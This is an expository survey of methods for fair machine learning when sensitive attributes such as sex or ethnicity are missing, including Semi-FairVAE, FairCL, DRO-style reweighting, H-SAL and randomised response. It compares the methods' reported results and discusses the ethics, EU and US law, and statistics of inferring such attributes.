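### Two encoders in Semi-FairVAE

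Adversarial debiasing conflicts with a semi-supervised autoencoder because the autoencoder needs good predictions of the sensitive attribute to reconstruct its input, whereas adversarial training is meant to make the representation useless for predicting that attribute. Wu and colleagues resolve this conflict in Semi-FairVAE by training two encoders with opposite objectives.

The bias-aware encoder produces a representation z_b, and a predictor is trained to recover the attribute from z_b as accurately as possible. The bias-free encoder produces z_f and is trained to prevent a discriminator from using z_f to recover the attribute.

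An orthogonality loss keeps the two representations apart:

L_orth = | z_f · z_b | / ( ‖z_f‖ ‖z_b‖ )

It is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, which is not enough to make z_f fair. Suppose z_b is (0, 1) for everyone, while z_f is (1, 0) for men and (−1, 0) for women. The vectors are at right angles for every person, but each person's sex can be read from z_f. Only the adversarial loss penalises such a solution.

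During training, the task classifier takes the sum z_f + z_b as input. If sex helps to predict income, z_b can supply that information, which reduces the need to encode it in z_f. After training, Wu and colleagues discard z_b and apply the same classifier to z_f alone.

A third encoder produces the autoencoder's code h. The decoder rebuilds the input from h and two estimates of the attribute, one from each of the other encoders. The treatment of an example depends on whether its attribute is recorded:

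| | Attribute recorded | Attribute missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task and orthogonality losses | Yes | Yes |
| Attribute prediction and adversarial losses | Yes | No |
| Decoder's input from the bias-aware side | True attribute | Predicted probabilities |
| Decoder's input from the bias-free side | Equal probabilities | Discriminator's probabilities |
| Entropy terms | None | One for each prediction |

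From the labelled examples, the decoder learns that the bias-aware input carries the attribute and that the bias-free input is always 50:50. Minimising the reconstruction error on unlabelled examples then pushes the bias-aware side towards accurate predictions. If the discriminator guesses confidently, the decoder receives an input unlike those it saw with labelled examples, which probably makes reconstruction worse.

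### Does the entropy term reward confidence?

For unlabelled examples, the autoencoder's part of the loss is

U(x) = Σₐ q(a | x) · L(x, a) − H(bias-aware prediction) − H(bias-free prediction)

Training minimises U, so both entropy terms reward uncertain predictions. This is intended for the bias-free prediction, but Wu and colleagues say the bias-aware term encourages more confident predictions, which contradicts the formula.

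The formula has the right sign. It matches the derivation by Kingma and colleagues, in which the entropy term also rewards uncertainty and the reconstruction losses push the model towards confident predictions.

In the census example, reversing the sign would make the classifier 100% certain that the person is a woman. It would also create a second point where training could settle, at 100% certainty that the person is a man. A classifier that started close to this wrong answer could get stuck there, even though that answer explains the record less well.

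Removing the bias-aware entropy term made Semi-FairVAE less accurate and less fair. If the code followed the formula, the term may have helped by preventing overconfidence. The code could also have used the opposite sign, in which case the paper's commentary on the term is accurate. The paper reports no result that distinguishes these explanations.

### Results on income and news recommendation

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, hiding it for 50 to 90% of the training examples. The table shows averages over five runs with a small neural network. Accuracy is in per cent and gaps are in percentage points.

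| Method | Accuracy, 10% labelled | Demographic parity gap, 10% labelled | Equal opportunity gap, 10% labelled | Demographic parity gap, 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.41 | 15.97 | 8.76 | 15.97 |
| Adversarial | 82.98 | 13.96 | 6.88 | 12.41 |
| Adversarial with self-training | 82.88 | 12.44 | 6.03 | 11.65 |
| Two encoders | 83.18 | 13.52 | 6.82 | 12.15 |
| Two encoders with self-training | 83.07 | 11.97 | 5.94 | 11.41 |
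| Semi-FairVAE | 83.23 | 11.06 | 5.60 | 10.81 |

Semi-FairVAE had the smallest gaps at both label ratios and was at least as accurate as the other fairness methods. With 10% of the labels, it was fairer than any of the others were with 50%.

The most informative comparison is with the model that uses two encoders and self-training, because it lacks only the autoencoder. At the 10% ratio, replacing self-training with the autoencoder reduced the parity gap by another 0.9 points. Wu and colleagues report that the improvements over the baselines are statistically significant, but the two encoders and self-training together achieved about four fifths of the total reduction.

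These results also weaken the case against pseudo-labels. On Adult, adding them to ordinary adversarial training reduced the parity gap from 13.96 to 12.44 points, so they made the fairness term more effective despite their errors.

Even the smallest gap in the table is about two thirds of the gap under plain training. Kenfack and colleagues brought the gap on Adult below 1 point with ordinary pseudo-labels by constraining the decisions directly. A fair representation should make up for its larger gap by offering protection for other tasks, but Wu and colleagues did not use a probe to measure how much information about sex remained on Adult. They show only a plot in which men and women overlap more than without the semi-supervised part.

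No run used all the attribute labels. Semi-FairVAE's gap shrank by only 0.25 points when the share of examples with attribute labels rose from 10% to 50%. This might suggest that few labels are enough, but it could equally mean that something else, such as the strength of the adversarial loss, kept the gap above 10 points.

The second test used the click histories of 10,000 readers of a news service. Gender was known for only 4,228 of them, even before Wu and colleagues hid any of the labels. They measured fairness by how accurately a classifier could guess a reader's gender from the top five recommended articles. The table shows the results for one of the three recommendation models they tried, at the 10% ratio. The ranking score is AUC, the chance that the model ranks an article the reader clicked above one they ignored.

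| Method | Ranking score | Accuracy in guessing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| Adversarial | 62.4 | 67.4 |
| Two encoders | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| Two encoders with self-training | 62.4 | 60.3 |
| Semi-FairVAE | 62.3 | 56.6 |

Men make up 59% of the readers whose gender is known. If the test data had the same proportion, a classifier could beat 56.6% by labelling every reader a man, so this classifier could infer almost nothing about gender from the recommendations. The improvement over self-training was larger than on Adult, with almost no loss in ranking quality.

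Wu and colleagues ran further tests with 20% of the labels, removing parts of the method. Rebuilding the input without either of the two attribute predictions reduced accuracy and fairness on both datasets. Removing the entropy term for the bias-free prediction made the model somewhat less fair.

Wu and colleagues also varied how many unlabelled examples the model used. Adding them improved fairness considerably at first, while accuracy declined slightly. Once unlabelled examples greatly outnumbered labelled ones, adding more improved fairness only a little and reduced accuracy further. They suggest that the loss on the labelled examples then has too little influence on training.

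The formula supports this explanation, because the total loss is a sum over all examples. At a label ratio of 1%, the sum has 99 unlabelled terms for every labelled one, and the attribute predictor's loss has no extra weight. Wu and colleagues recommend limiting the amount of unlabelled data. Scaling up the classification loss, as Kingma and colleagues did, might have the same effect without discarding examples.

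Strengthening the adversarial loss improved fairness at first, then reduced it. If the discriminator is wrong for nearly everyone, reversing its predictions recovers the attribute. The encoder should therefore be trained so that the discriminator is right half the time.

Semi-FairVAE requires a categorical attribute and cannot handle a group that appears only in the test data. Wu and colleagues also warn that it may need additional techniques if one group is very rare.

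### FairCL: two versions of every face

Semi-FairVAE needs task labels for training. FairCL, which Zhang, Kuang and colleagues developed for photographs, does not.

FairCL builds on contrastive learning. SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, makes two random variations of every photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The encoder learns to give the two variations similar representations and to separate these from the representations of other photographs.

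This encourages the encoder to record sex. Suppose one entry of the representation is +1 for men and −1 for women. Two variations of a photograph always have the same value for this entry, which makes their representations more similar and lowers one part of the loss. The entry also helps to separate the photograph from those of the other sex, which lowers the other part.

FairCL reverses these incentives with an image editor that can render any face as a man or a woman. The editor is a generative network that takes an image and the desired attribute value. During training, one loss makes its output look realistic, another gives it the requested attribute, and a third preserves the rest of the image.

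Training the editor requires labelled faces, and only a few are available. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the editor and an attribute classifier supply each other with training data:

1. Train both on the attribute-labelled images.
2. Use the classifier to label the other images, and add those with a confidence above 0.9 to the editor's training set.
3. Train the editor on the larger set and use it to change the attribute in these images.
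4. Add the edited images that the classifier recognises with high confidence to the classifier's training set, and retrain the classifier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no new images pass the threshold.

The editor then makes a male and a female version of every photograph. When the classifier is confident about the original, FairCL uses the original in place of the matching version. It discards pairs with low average confidence.

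The encoder trains on the remaining pairs without any attribute or task labels. If z⁰ₖ and z¹ₖ are the representations of the two versions of image k, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar pairs from dissimilar ones, the loss for that image is

−log [ exp(z⁰ₖ · z¹ₖ / τ) / ( Σ exp(z⁰ₖ · z⁰ₗ / τ) + Σ exp(z¹ₖ · z¹ₗ / τ) ) ]

where the sums run over the other images l in the batch. The numerator pulls the two versions together. The denominator pushes different faces apart, but it compares men only with men and women only with women.

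Both parts of the loss now penalize an entry that records sex, because it makes the two versions of one face less similar and makes different people of the same sex more similar.

A further step lets the user trade accuracy for fairness. During training, a linear probe tries to predict the attribute from the representation. When the loss computes the similarity between the two versions, it gives more weight to the entries the probe relies on, so differences in those entries increase the loss more. A parameter α sets the strength of this weighting.

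### Results on CelebA

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept 5% of the attribute labels. They trained each encoder, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier on its representations. The table shows results for predicting "attractive" with sex as the attribute. The equalized odds gap here averages the differences between the groups.

| Method | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
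| SimCLR | 36.2 | 77.1 |
| CGL with adversarial debiasing | 21.3 | 73.4 |
| CGL with a fair autoencoder | 19.1 | 72.7 |
| FairCL, α = 0.5 | 16.8 | 75.3 |
| FairCL, α = 2 | 14.6 | 74.2 |
| CGL with supervised fair contrastive learning | 17.4 | 75.3 |
| CGL with Group DRO | 14.2 | 73.8 |

FairCL's gap was less than half of SimCLR's, and its accuracy was less than 2 points lower. It was also fairer and more accurate than the two other methods that train an encoder without task labels, which both used pseudo-labels from CGL.

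The last two methods in the table also used task labels, though only for the 5% of images with a recorded attribute. Group DRO had a smaller gap than FairCL with the default α but was 1.5 points less accurate. With the higher α, FairCL almost matched Group DRO's gap and remained slightly more accurate. For predicting "big nose", FairCL with the higher α had a smaller gap than Group DRO (6.2 points versus 7.9) and higher accuracy (79.1% versus 77.1%).

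The comparison with supervised contrastive learning comes closer to testing whether pseudo-labels themselves do harm, because both methods are contrastive. They had the same accuracy, and their gaps differed by only 0.6 points. FairCL has the practical advantage of not needing task labels, but the result gives little support to the claim that pseudo-labels seriously damage a fairness loss.

FairCL also worked with BYOL, a contrastive method that does not push different images apart. The gap for "attractive" fell from 38.8 to 19.2 points, while accuracy fell from 77.9 to 76.2%.

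Zhang and colleagues did not train FairCL with all attribute labels, so the nearest comparison is with another method. *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* (Nielsen and Nguyen, 2024) describes a method that needs the attribute of every image and gives more weight to comparisons between people with similar attributes. On CelebA, with sex and age as attributes, it had a gap of 23.5 points and an accuracy of 73.7%. FairCL had a gap of 24.5 points and an accuracy of 74.1% with a twentieth of the attribute labels. A stricter version of Nielsen and Nguyen's method reduced the gap to 18.7 points, but its accuracy fell to 70.4%. The methods also differ in other ways, so these results do not isolate the effect of missing attributes.

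Edited images can help even when the edits are poor. On UTKFace, Zhang and colleagues used another editor to change race, with race labels for 10% of the images, and found that the changes were not very obvious. Yet when race and gender were strongly correlated in the training data, FairCL with BYOL reduced the gap in gender recognition from 13.1 to 8.9 points and raised accuracy from 86.4 to 89.7%. Some of this improvement may come from training on more varied images. A control in which the editor changed something unrelated to race would show how much.

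### Pseudo-labels inside the editor

FairCL doesn't use pseudo-labels in the final training stage, but its editor and classifier learn from them. If errors in the pseudo-labels passed through the editor into the representation, FairCL would lose its advantage.

Zhang and colleagues varied the confidence threshold, which controls both the pseudo-labels that the editor learns from and the pairs that the encoder sees:

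| Threshold | Pairs removed | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 28.4% | 15.8 | 75.0 |
| 0.90 | 20.0% | 16.8 | 75.3 |
| 0.80 | 11.6% | 18.0 | 75.8 |
| 0 | 0% | 20.2 | 76.7 |
| SimCLR | – | 36.2 | 77.1 |

Fairness declined as more doubtful images were included, so the errors do matter. But even without filtering, FairCL kept more than 80% of the improvement it achieved at the default threshold of 0.9.

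The way FairCL uses its pairs may explain this. Suppose the classifier confidently labels a photograph of a woman as male. FairCL then uses the original as the "male" version and uses the editor to generate a female one. Both images show a woman, so the pair acts much like an ordinary SimCLR pair, and pulling the two images together doesn't train the encoder to ignore sex. A moderate number of such errors should therefore weaken the fairness training without making it increase unfairness between the real groups.

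Systematic errors are harder to rule out. The same classifier labels the editor's training data and later filters the pairs, so a mistake it makes with high confidence can pass every check. The filter might also remove more faces from some groups than others. Zhang and colleagues report how many pairs it removed, but not who appeared in them.

An editor trained in advance on other data would avoid part of this problem. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions and needs no further training on the photographs it edits. Its edits also needed checking, since only 230 of 720 edited CelebA images received a "correct" vote from at least three of five annotators.

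Other methods can supply the pairs for tables of personal data, where an image editor is no use. *DualFair* (2023) generates a version of each record with the sensitive attribute changed. *FairContrast* (2025) instead pairs real people from different groups who have the same favourable outcome. This removes the risk of unrealistic edits but requires each person's sensitive attribute and task label.

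### Lipstick and hair length

The other objection to FairCL is that its editor changes more than sex. In CelebA, over 80% of the women wear lipstick and fewer than 1% of the men do. The editor learns this association and sometimes adds lipstick when it changes a man's face into a woman's. The encoder then learns to represent a face the same way with or without lipstick, so a later classifier can no longer detect it.

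Zhang and colleagues call this an open problem. They did not measure the loss because fewer than 50 test images showed men with lipstick. They excluded heavy make-up, moustaches and beards as tasks for the same reason. They report that the editor does not change features with a weaker link to sex, such as a big nose.

Demographic parity, however, requires removing information about lipstick from the representation, whether or not the method uses an editor. If a representation shows exactly who wears lipstick, a vendor can accept only those people, and the acceptance rates of women and men then differ by at least 79 percentage points. The total variation distance d is therefore at least 0.79, whereas parity requires it to be close to zero. Losing this information matters if a later task legitimately depends on it.

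An editor that changes too little causes the opposite problem. Jung, Yu and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA while pulling together the original and edited versions of each face. Changing a person's apparent sex altered the prediction for 2.5% of the test faces, compared with 10.3% under plain training. But the equalized odds gap, measured as the largest difference, rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points.

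They attribute this to features that correlate with sex but that a change of sex would not alter, such as hair length. Both faces in an edited pair have the same hair length, so the loss does not discourage the network from using it. Editing hair length instead changed predictions for 20.4% of the faces, compared with 15.3% under plain training. The network apparently relied more on hair length once it could no longer rely on the features that the sex edit changes.

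Jung and colleagues prove that if a classifier's predictions do not change with sex, the gap cannot exceed a measure of the classifier's sensitivity to such correlated features. To reduce this sensitivity, they use a plainly trained network as a teacher, because it depends less on hair length. They average the teacher's representations of the two versions of a face and train a new network to match that average for both. Averaging cancels much of what the teacher encodes about sex, and matching the teacher limits the new network's dependence on hair length. The gap fell to 13.2 points, while accuracy fell from 95.5% under plain training to 93.1%.

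FairCL may have avoided the increase in the gap partly because its editor is imprecise. The editor changes lipstick along with sex, which trains the encoder to ignore a proxy that a more precise editor would leave in place. FairCL's loss also differs, since it compares each face only with others of the same sex. Zhang and colleagues did not test how much the encoder relied on hair length.

*CAD-VAE* (2025) makes this kind of change deliberately. It stores features related to both the task and the attribute in a separate part of the code. Replacing that part along with the attribute adds make-up to female faces and a moustache to male ones. The user can decide whether a pair should differ only in sex or also in related features.

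## The case against inferring the attribute

Most of the methods described so far predict sex or ethnicity for people whose records lack it, even if only during training. Critics object to making these predictions at all, however accurate they are.

### Why leave a blank field blank

Someone who skips the ethnicity question on a loan form may fear discrimination or think the lender has no business knowing. A lender that uses an attribute classifier to estimate the missing answers overrides that choice, using information the applicants gave for another purpose.

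An attribute classifier that identifies gay users so that a recommendation system can treat them fairly would identify them just as well for a hostile employer or government. Deleting the predictions after training doesn't prevent this if someone keeps the classifier. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that methods for detecting hidden signals of bias could help others profile users.

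The classifier can only assign the categories in its training labels, and some people reject those categories. It labels a non-binary person as a man or a woman, and assigns a person of mixed descent to one of four ethnic groups. For their tests, Shao and colleagues assigned a gender to users of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange by matching display names against lists of baby names from England and Wales, although the users come from many countries. They caution that display names and countries are only proxies for identity.

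None of this rules out fairness training as such, since neither masking nor Worst-off DRO infers anyone's attribute.

### The law in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so the prohibition matters for the ethnicity labels in COMPAS and UTKFace but not for the sex labels in Adult and CelebA.

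In case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, the EU Court of Justice ruled that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person" counts as processing special-category data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. The authorities published the declarations online, and a declaration could reveal a person's sexual orientation by naming their partner. In *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the law firm Matheson reads the ruling as covering any personal data that may indirectly reveal a sensitive fact.

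The case was about a deduction from a partner's name, so it does not settle how the law treats a statistical guess that may be wrong. But an ethnicity pseudo-label exists only to indicate someone's ethnicity, so an organisation should expect it to count as special-category data. The same reasoning could extend to surnames and photographs, so the prohibition may still apply to an organisation that declines to infer the attribute.

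The EU AI Act of 2024 created an exception that let only providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, extended the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Under the new Article 4a, they may process such data where this is strictly necessary to address biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination.

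The organisation may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must limit access and reuse, and record why it needed the data. It must not share the data with anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that the exception should stay narrow.

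The exception already applies, although the amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 4a does not mention inferred attributes. It could arguably permit an organisation to predict ethnicity, but only if methods that do not use ethnicity would be ineffective. Test results for those methods may therefore matter legally.

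In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, but its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally forbids them to ask applicants about either. The main exception is mortgages, for which lenders must request this information for monitoring. The ban on asking does not by itself settle whether a lender may estimate the attribute. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that companies in credit, employment and health care can collect or infer sensitive attributes to combat discrimination.

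### Protecting whoever the model serves worst

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is one way to do without A. It uses the model's errors to identify who needs protection, and assumes only that every group has at least k members. No group's average loss can then exceed the average of the k largest individual losses. Suppose four people have losses of 2.0, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and six others each have a loss of 0.1. If every group has at least two members, no group can have an average loss above 1.8, whoever belongs to it. Training that lowers this upper limit improves the guarantee for every possible group of at least the minimum size.

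Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains the main model to minimise a weighted loss, while a second network gives more weight to examples with a high loss. A very simple second network can only upweight recognisable kinds of people, so it should be less likely to upweight individual mislabelled examples. But *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024) says that outliers can easily influence such methods.

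DRO and ARL both pursue max-min fairness, which means making the model as accurate as possible for the group it serves worst. This can leave other gaps between groups unchanged. The perfect model in the earlier bank example makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies max-min fairness, yet it has a demographic parity gap of 30 points. Ni and colleagues add that if the task labels are biased, fitting them better for a minority may widen the gap. Chai, Jang and Wang, in *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation* (2022), argue that max-min objectives may be too strict to improve group fairness and may greatly reduce accuracy.

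### Reweighting a contrastive encoder

*Self-Supervised Fair Representation Learning without Demographics* (Chai and Wang, 2022) applies the max-min idea to representations. The training set has no task labels, but a smaller validation set does. Neither set includes the sensitive attribute.

The encoder learns by contrastive learning, as in SimCLR. A high contrastive loss does not reliably show that a person is hard to classify, partly because the method pushes apart people who share a task label. Chai and Wang therefore take the classification loss on the validation set as their guide. In each step, they

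1. freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to the validation set;
2. average the k largest validation losses and compute the gradient of this average with respect to the encoder's parameters;
3. compute the gradient of each training example's contrastive loss and take its inner product with the gradient from step 2;
4. set negative products to zero, rescale the rest so that the average weight is 1, and update the encoder with the weighted examples.

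If four training examples have inner products of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.4, their weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The encoder learns only from examples that also improve its results for the people it currently serves worst.

The table shows accuracy in per cent and equalized odds gaps in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The validation set was a quarter the size of the training set. "Adjusted thresholds" applies a different decision threshold to each group. TAC is a fairness method that was given every task label and every attribute.

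| Method | Attributes used | Adult, sex: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS, race: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | None | 84.1 | 22.8 | 64.0 | 38.3 |
| DRO | None | 81.4 | 19.4 | 62.2 | 30.4 |
| ARL | None | 82.3 | 18.3 | 63.2 | 29.5 |
| Chai and Wang | None | 82.8 | 17.6 | 63.7 | 24.4 |
| Adjusted thresholds | Validation set | 82.2 | 10.2 | 63.0 | 17.6 |
| TAC | All | 84.1 | 8.2 | 63.8 | 4.7 |

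Chai and Wang's method had the smallest gaps of the methods that don't use attributes, though its lead over ARL on Adult was within the variation between runs. Adjusting the thresholds using attributes from only the validation set reduced the gaps considerably further. But thresholds that differ by group require everyone's attribute at decision time, so this doesn't work for people who withhold it.

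An advantage of ignoring the sensitive attribute is that the method is not tied to a single one. When TAC used sex instead of race on COMPAS, the gap between races was 29.7 points, compared with 24.4 points for Chai and Wang's method. An organisation that corrects only for the attribute it has on file may still treat people unfairly on another.

However, the result offers little protection as a fair representation, because nothing in the loss discourages the encoder from recording A. Chai and Wang did not use a probe to measure how much of A remained. Giving more weight to badly served people could even lead the encoder to record more about their group, if this improves predictions.

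### Reckoner and prediction confidence

Ni and colleagues start from the observation that ordinary classifiers can produce larger differences between groups where they are more confident. On COMPAS, they compared a logistic regression's true and false positive and negative rates for Black and white defendants. The rates differed by at most 13 points where the model was less than 60% confident, but by 35 to 37 points where it was more than 80% confident. Ni and colleagues suspect that the classifier learns biased task labels as if they were reliable patterns.

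Their method, Reckoner, uses confidence in the task prediction in place of A. It splits the training data at 60% confidence and starts one network on each part. The high-confidence network then predicts task labels, and the low-confidence network trains on these predictions for three iterations. Next, Reckoner blends the two networks:

new high-confidence weights = α · high-confidence weights + (1 − α) · low-confidence weights

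The high-confidence network takes a training step on the true task labels, and the low-confidence network returns to its starting point. Reckoner also adds learned noise to the inputs, which is meant to leave only the information the task needs.

The aim is to reduce demographic parity and equalized odds gaps, though neither appears in the loss. On COMPAS, the equalized odds gap was 17.5 points, compared with about 23 for DRO and ARL, at similar accuracy. On New Adult, with race as the attribute, the gap was 5.8 points, compared with 11.6 for DRO and 11.8 for ARL.

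The confidence split may not be the source of the improvement. When Ni and colleagues removed the second network and kept only the noise, the gap on New Adult fell to 4.8 points and accuracy rose slightly. On COMPAS, the gap grew by only half a point, which is within the variation between runs. Their comparison does not include a network trained in the ordinary way, so it is also unclear how much the noise helped.

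The starting observation also has a simpler explanation. People near a classifier's decision boundary fall on either side of it almost at random, so the gaps there would be small for nearly any classifier. A network trained on these people's data has not necessarily learned a fairer rule.

### Erasing what profiles reveal

Shao and colleagues predict whether a Stack Exchange answer is helpful, and they take the missing information from what users choose to write about themselves. A user's "About me" text may mention a university, a city or a first language, and the representation of the user's answer may contain traces of the same background.

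Their method, H-SAL, erases the directions in which the two vary together. If xᵢ is the representation of an answer and hᵢ that of its author's profile, H-SAL computes

Ω = average of xᵢ hᵢᵀ over all examples

A singular value decomposition of Ω finds the directions in x that covary most with the profiles. H-SAL removes the top k of them:

x̂ = (I − U Uᵀ) x

where the columns of U are these k directions. Suppose x has two entries, whose covariances with a single profile feature are 0.8 and 0.6. The direction to remove is (0.8, 0.6). A representation (2, 1) has a component of 2.2 along it, and subtracting 2.2 · (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.24, −0.32). After this step, no linear trace of the profile feature remains in the representations.

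Profiles are needed only to find the directions. H-SAL can then apply the same projection to people who have written nothing about themselves.

Fairness here means equal opportunity. With more than two groups, the gap is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates. The table compares H-SAL with SAL, an earlier method that finds the directions from the true attribute labels. The figures are averages over three language models, with gaps in percentage points and accuracy in per cent.

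| Community and attribute | Gap before | Gap, SAL | Gap, H-SAL | Accuracy before | Accuracy, SAL | Accuracy, H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| Stack Overflow, reputation | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 67.5 |
| English, engagement | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 61.7 |
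| Super User, gender | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Stack Overflow, gender | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 54.3 |

H-SAL often matched or beat the method that had the labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that a label such as "United States" is a coarse summary, while a profile contains many related cues. Removing random directions barely changed the gaps, so the profiles supply useful information.

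The comparison favours H-SAL in one respect, because H-SAL removed 50 directions, whereas labels with a few categories can identify only a few directions to remove. Removing 50 also lowered accuracy. Half of the answers count as helpful, so guessing scores 50%. On Mathematics with country as the attribute, H-SAL lost more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

H-SAL also does not remove an attribute that affects how people write answers but is not reflected in their profiles. Using profiles does not necessarily avoid the GDPR either, since a profile can indirectly reveal ethnicity or religion, though the GDPR's exception for data that people have manifestly made public might apply to a public profile.

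### Asking for a randomised answer

An organisation can also ask for the attribute in a way that gives each person deniability. In randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they toss again and answer according to the result. The answer is true 75% of the time.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people belong to group 1. On average, 225 of them report group 1, as do 175 of the 700 others, for a total of 400. The organisation can work backwards from this 40%:

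true share = (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30

It learns much less about any one person. Someone who reports group 1 belongs to it with a probability of only 225/400, or 56%.

The same correction works for fairness gaps. If a model accepts 50% of group 1 and 70% of group 0, it accepts 58.75% of those who report group 1 and 67.5% of those who report group 0. The measured gap is 8.75 points instead of 20, but the organisation knows the proportions of true members in each reported group and can calculate the true gap. The corrected estimate is noisier, and here the survey would need about four and a half times as many people to be as precise as one with true answers.

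Local differential privacy measures the protection with a number ε, where a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. For a two-valued attribute, the chance of a false answer is 1/(e^ε + 1), so answers that are true 75% of the time correspond to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

Chen and colleagues combine such answers with a small "clean" set of people whose true attribute is on record. Their method, FairSP, corrects the noise before adversarial debiasing:

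1. A classifier learns to predict the reported answer from a person's other features.
2. FairSP runs it on the clean set and averages its predictions within each true group. If members of group 1 have a 75% average chance of reporting group 1, FairSP takes 75% as their truth rate.
3. A second classifier learns to predict the true attribute. For the clean set, its loss compares the prediction with the truth. For everyone else, FairSP first converts the prediction into an expected report. A 90% chance of belonging to group 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, which the loss compares with the actual report.
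4. The encoder trains against two discriminators, one for the clean attributes and one for the corrected ones.

The estimate in step 2 is correct only if the features determine the attribute, which Chen and colleagues assume. If the features predict group 1 with an average probability of 80% for its true members, a truth rate of 75% is estimated as 65%. An organisation that designed the survey already knows the truth rate and could use it directly. The clean set would still help in steps 3 and 4.

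In the main tests, 20% of the training examples had clean attributes and the rest had randomised ones. The table shows results on the Adult dataset with ε = 1, where 27% of the randomised attributes are false.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.9 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial, clean attributes only | 84.9 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Adversarial, randomised attributes only | 84.4 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
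| Adversarial, both, uncorrected | 84.5 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| FairSP | 84.6 | 7.5 | 1.3 |

FairSP substantially reduced the equal opportunity gap, although its result varied by 1.4 points between runs. It left most of the parity gap in place. In a further test with more noise, its fairness stayed relatively stable even when only 0.02% of the training examples (about five people) were clean. In that case, nearly all the information about the attribute must have come from the randomised answers.

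The objection to inference applies to FairSP, because its second classifier predicts the true attribute of everyone who gave a randomised answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that local differential privacy does not fully protect people against inference from their other features.

FairSP's proof of equal opportunity needs much the same independence assumption as FairGNN's proof of demographic parity. The coin tosses guarantee that this assumption holds for the original answers, but the correction loses that guarantee because it uses predictions. An organisation with enough original answers can avoid inference by using those answers and adjusting for the known rate of truthful answers.

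### How to check a gap without the attribute

Those who favour inference reply that, without any attribute, an organisation cannot target a gap between groups or check whether it has closed. The tests above support them. On COMPAS, the gap between races was about five times as large with Chai and Wang's method as with the method that used full labels. H-SAL increased the gender gap on Stack Overflow, which could be detected only because the test data included gender labels. Without such labels, a user of H-SAL also cannot tell how many directions to remove.

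This argument supports collecting the attribute from some people more strongly than it supports predicting it for everyone else. With a random sample of 2,000 people who state their attribute, we can estimate a gap with a standard error of 2 or 3 points, as in the earlier masking example. Many people may agree to take part, since Chen and colleagues cite research in which most respondents accepted researchers with ethics approval seeing their sensitive data. We can also use the same sample to compute a masked fairness term.

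People who volunteer the attribute may differ from those who refuse. Inference does not remove this problem, because the organisation has no true labels to check its predictions against for those who refuse. Randomised answers may help more, if the deniability persuades some of these people to respond.

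## What wrong attribute labels do to fairness

Besides the ethical question, supporters of inferring sensitive attributes have to address whether a model that treats the predicted groups alike also treats the real groups alike. That depends more on which people are mislabeled than on how many are.

### Errors unrelated to the decision

Suppose a model accepts 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, a true gap of 20 points. An attribute classifier sorts everyone into two predicted groups. Let a be the share of predicted group 1 who really belong to group 1, and b the share of predicted group 0 who really belong to group 0.

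Assume that, among people with the same true attribute, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. The model then accepts misplaced people at the same rate as the rest of their true group. With p₁ and p₀ for the true acceptance rates,

rate in predicted group 1 = a · p₁ + (1 − a) · p₀

rate in predicted group 0 = (1 − b) · p₁ + b · p₀

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

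measured gap = (a + b − 1) · (p₁ − p₀)

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the measured rates are 48% and 36%, so the gap of 20 points appears as 12.

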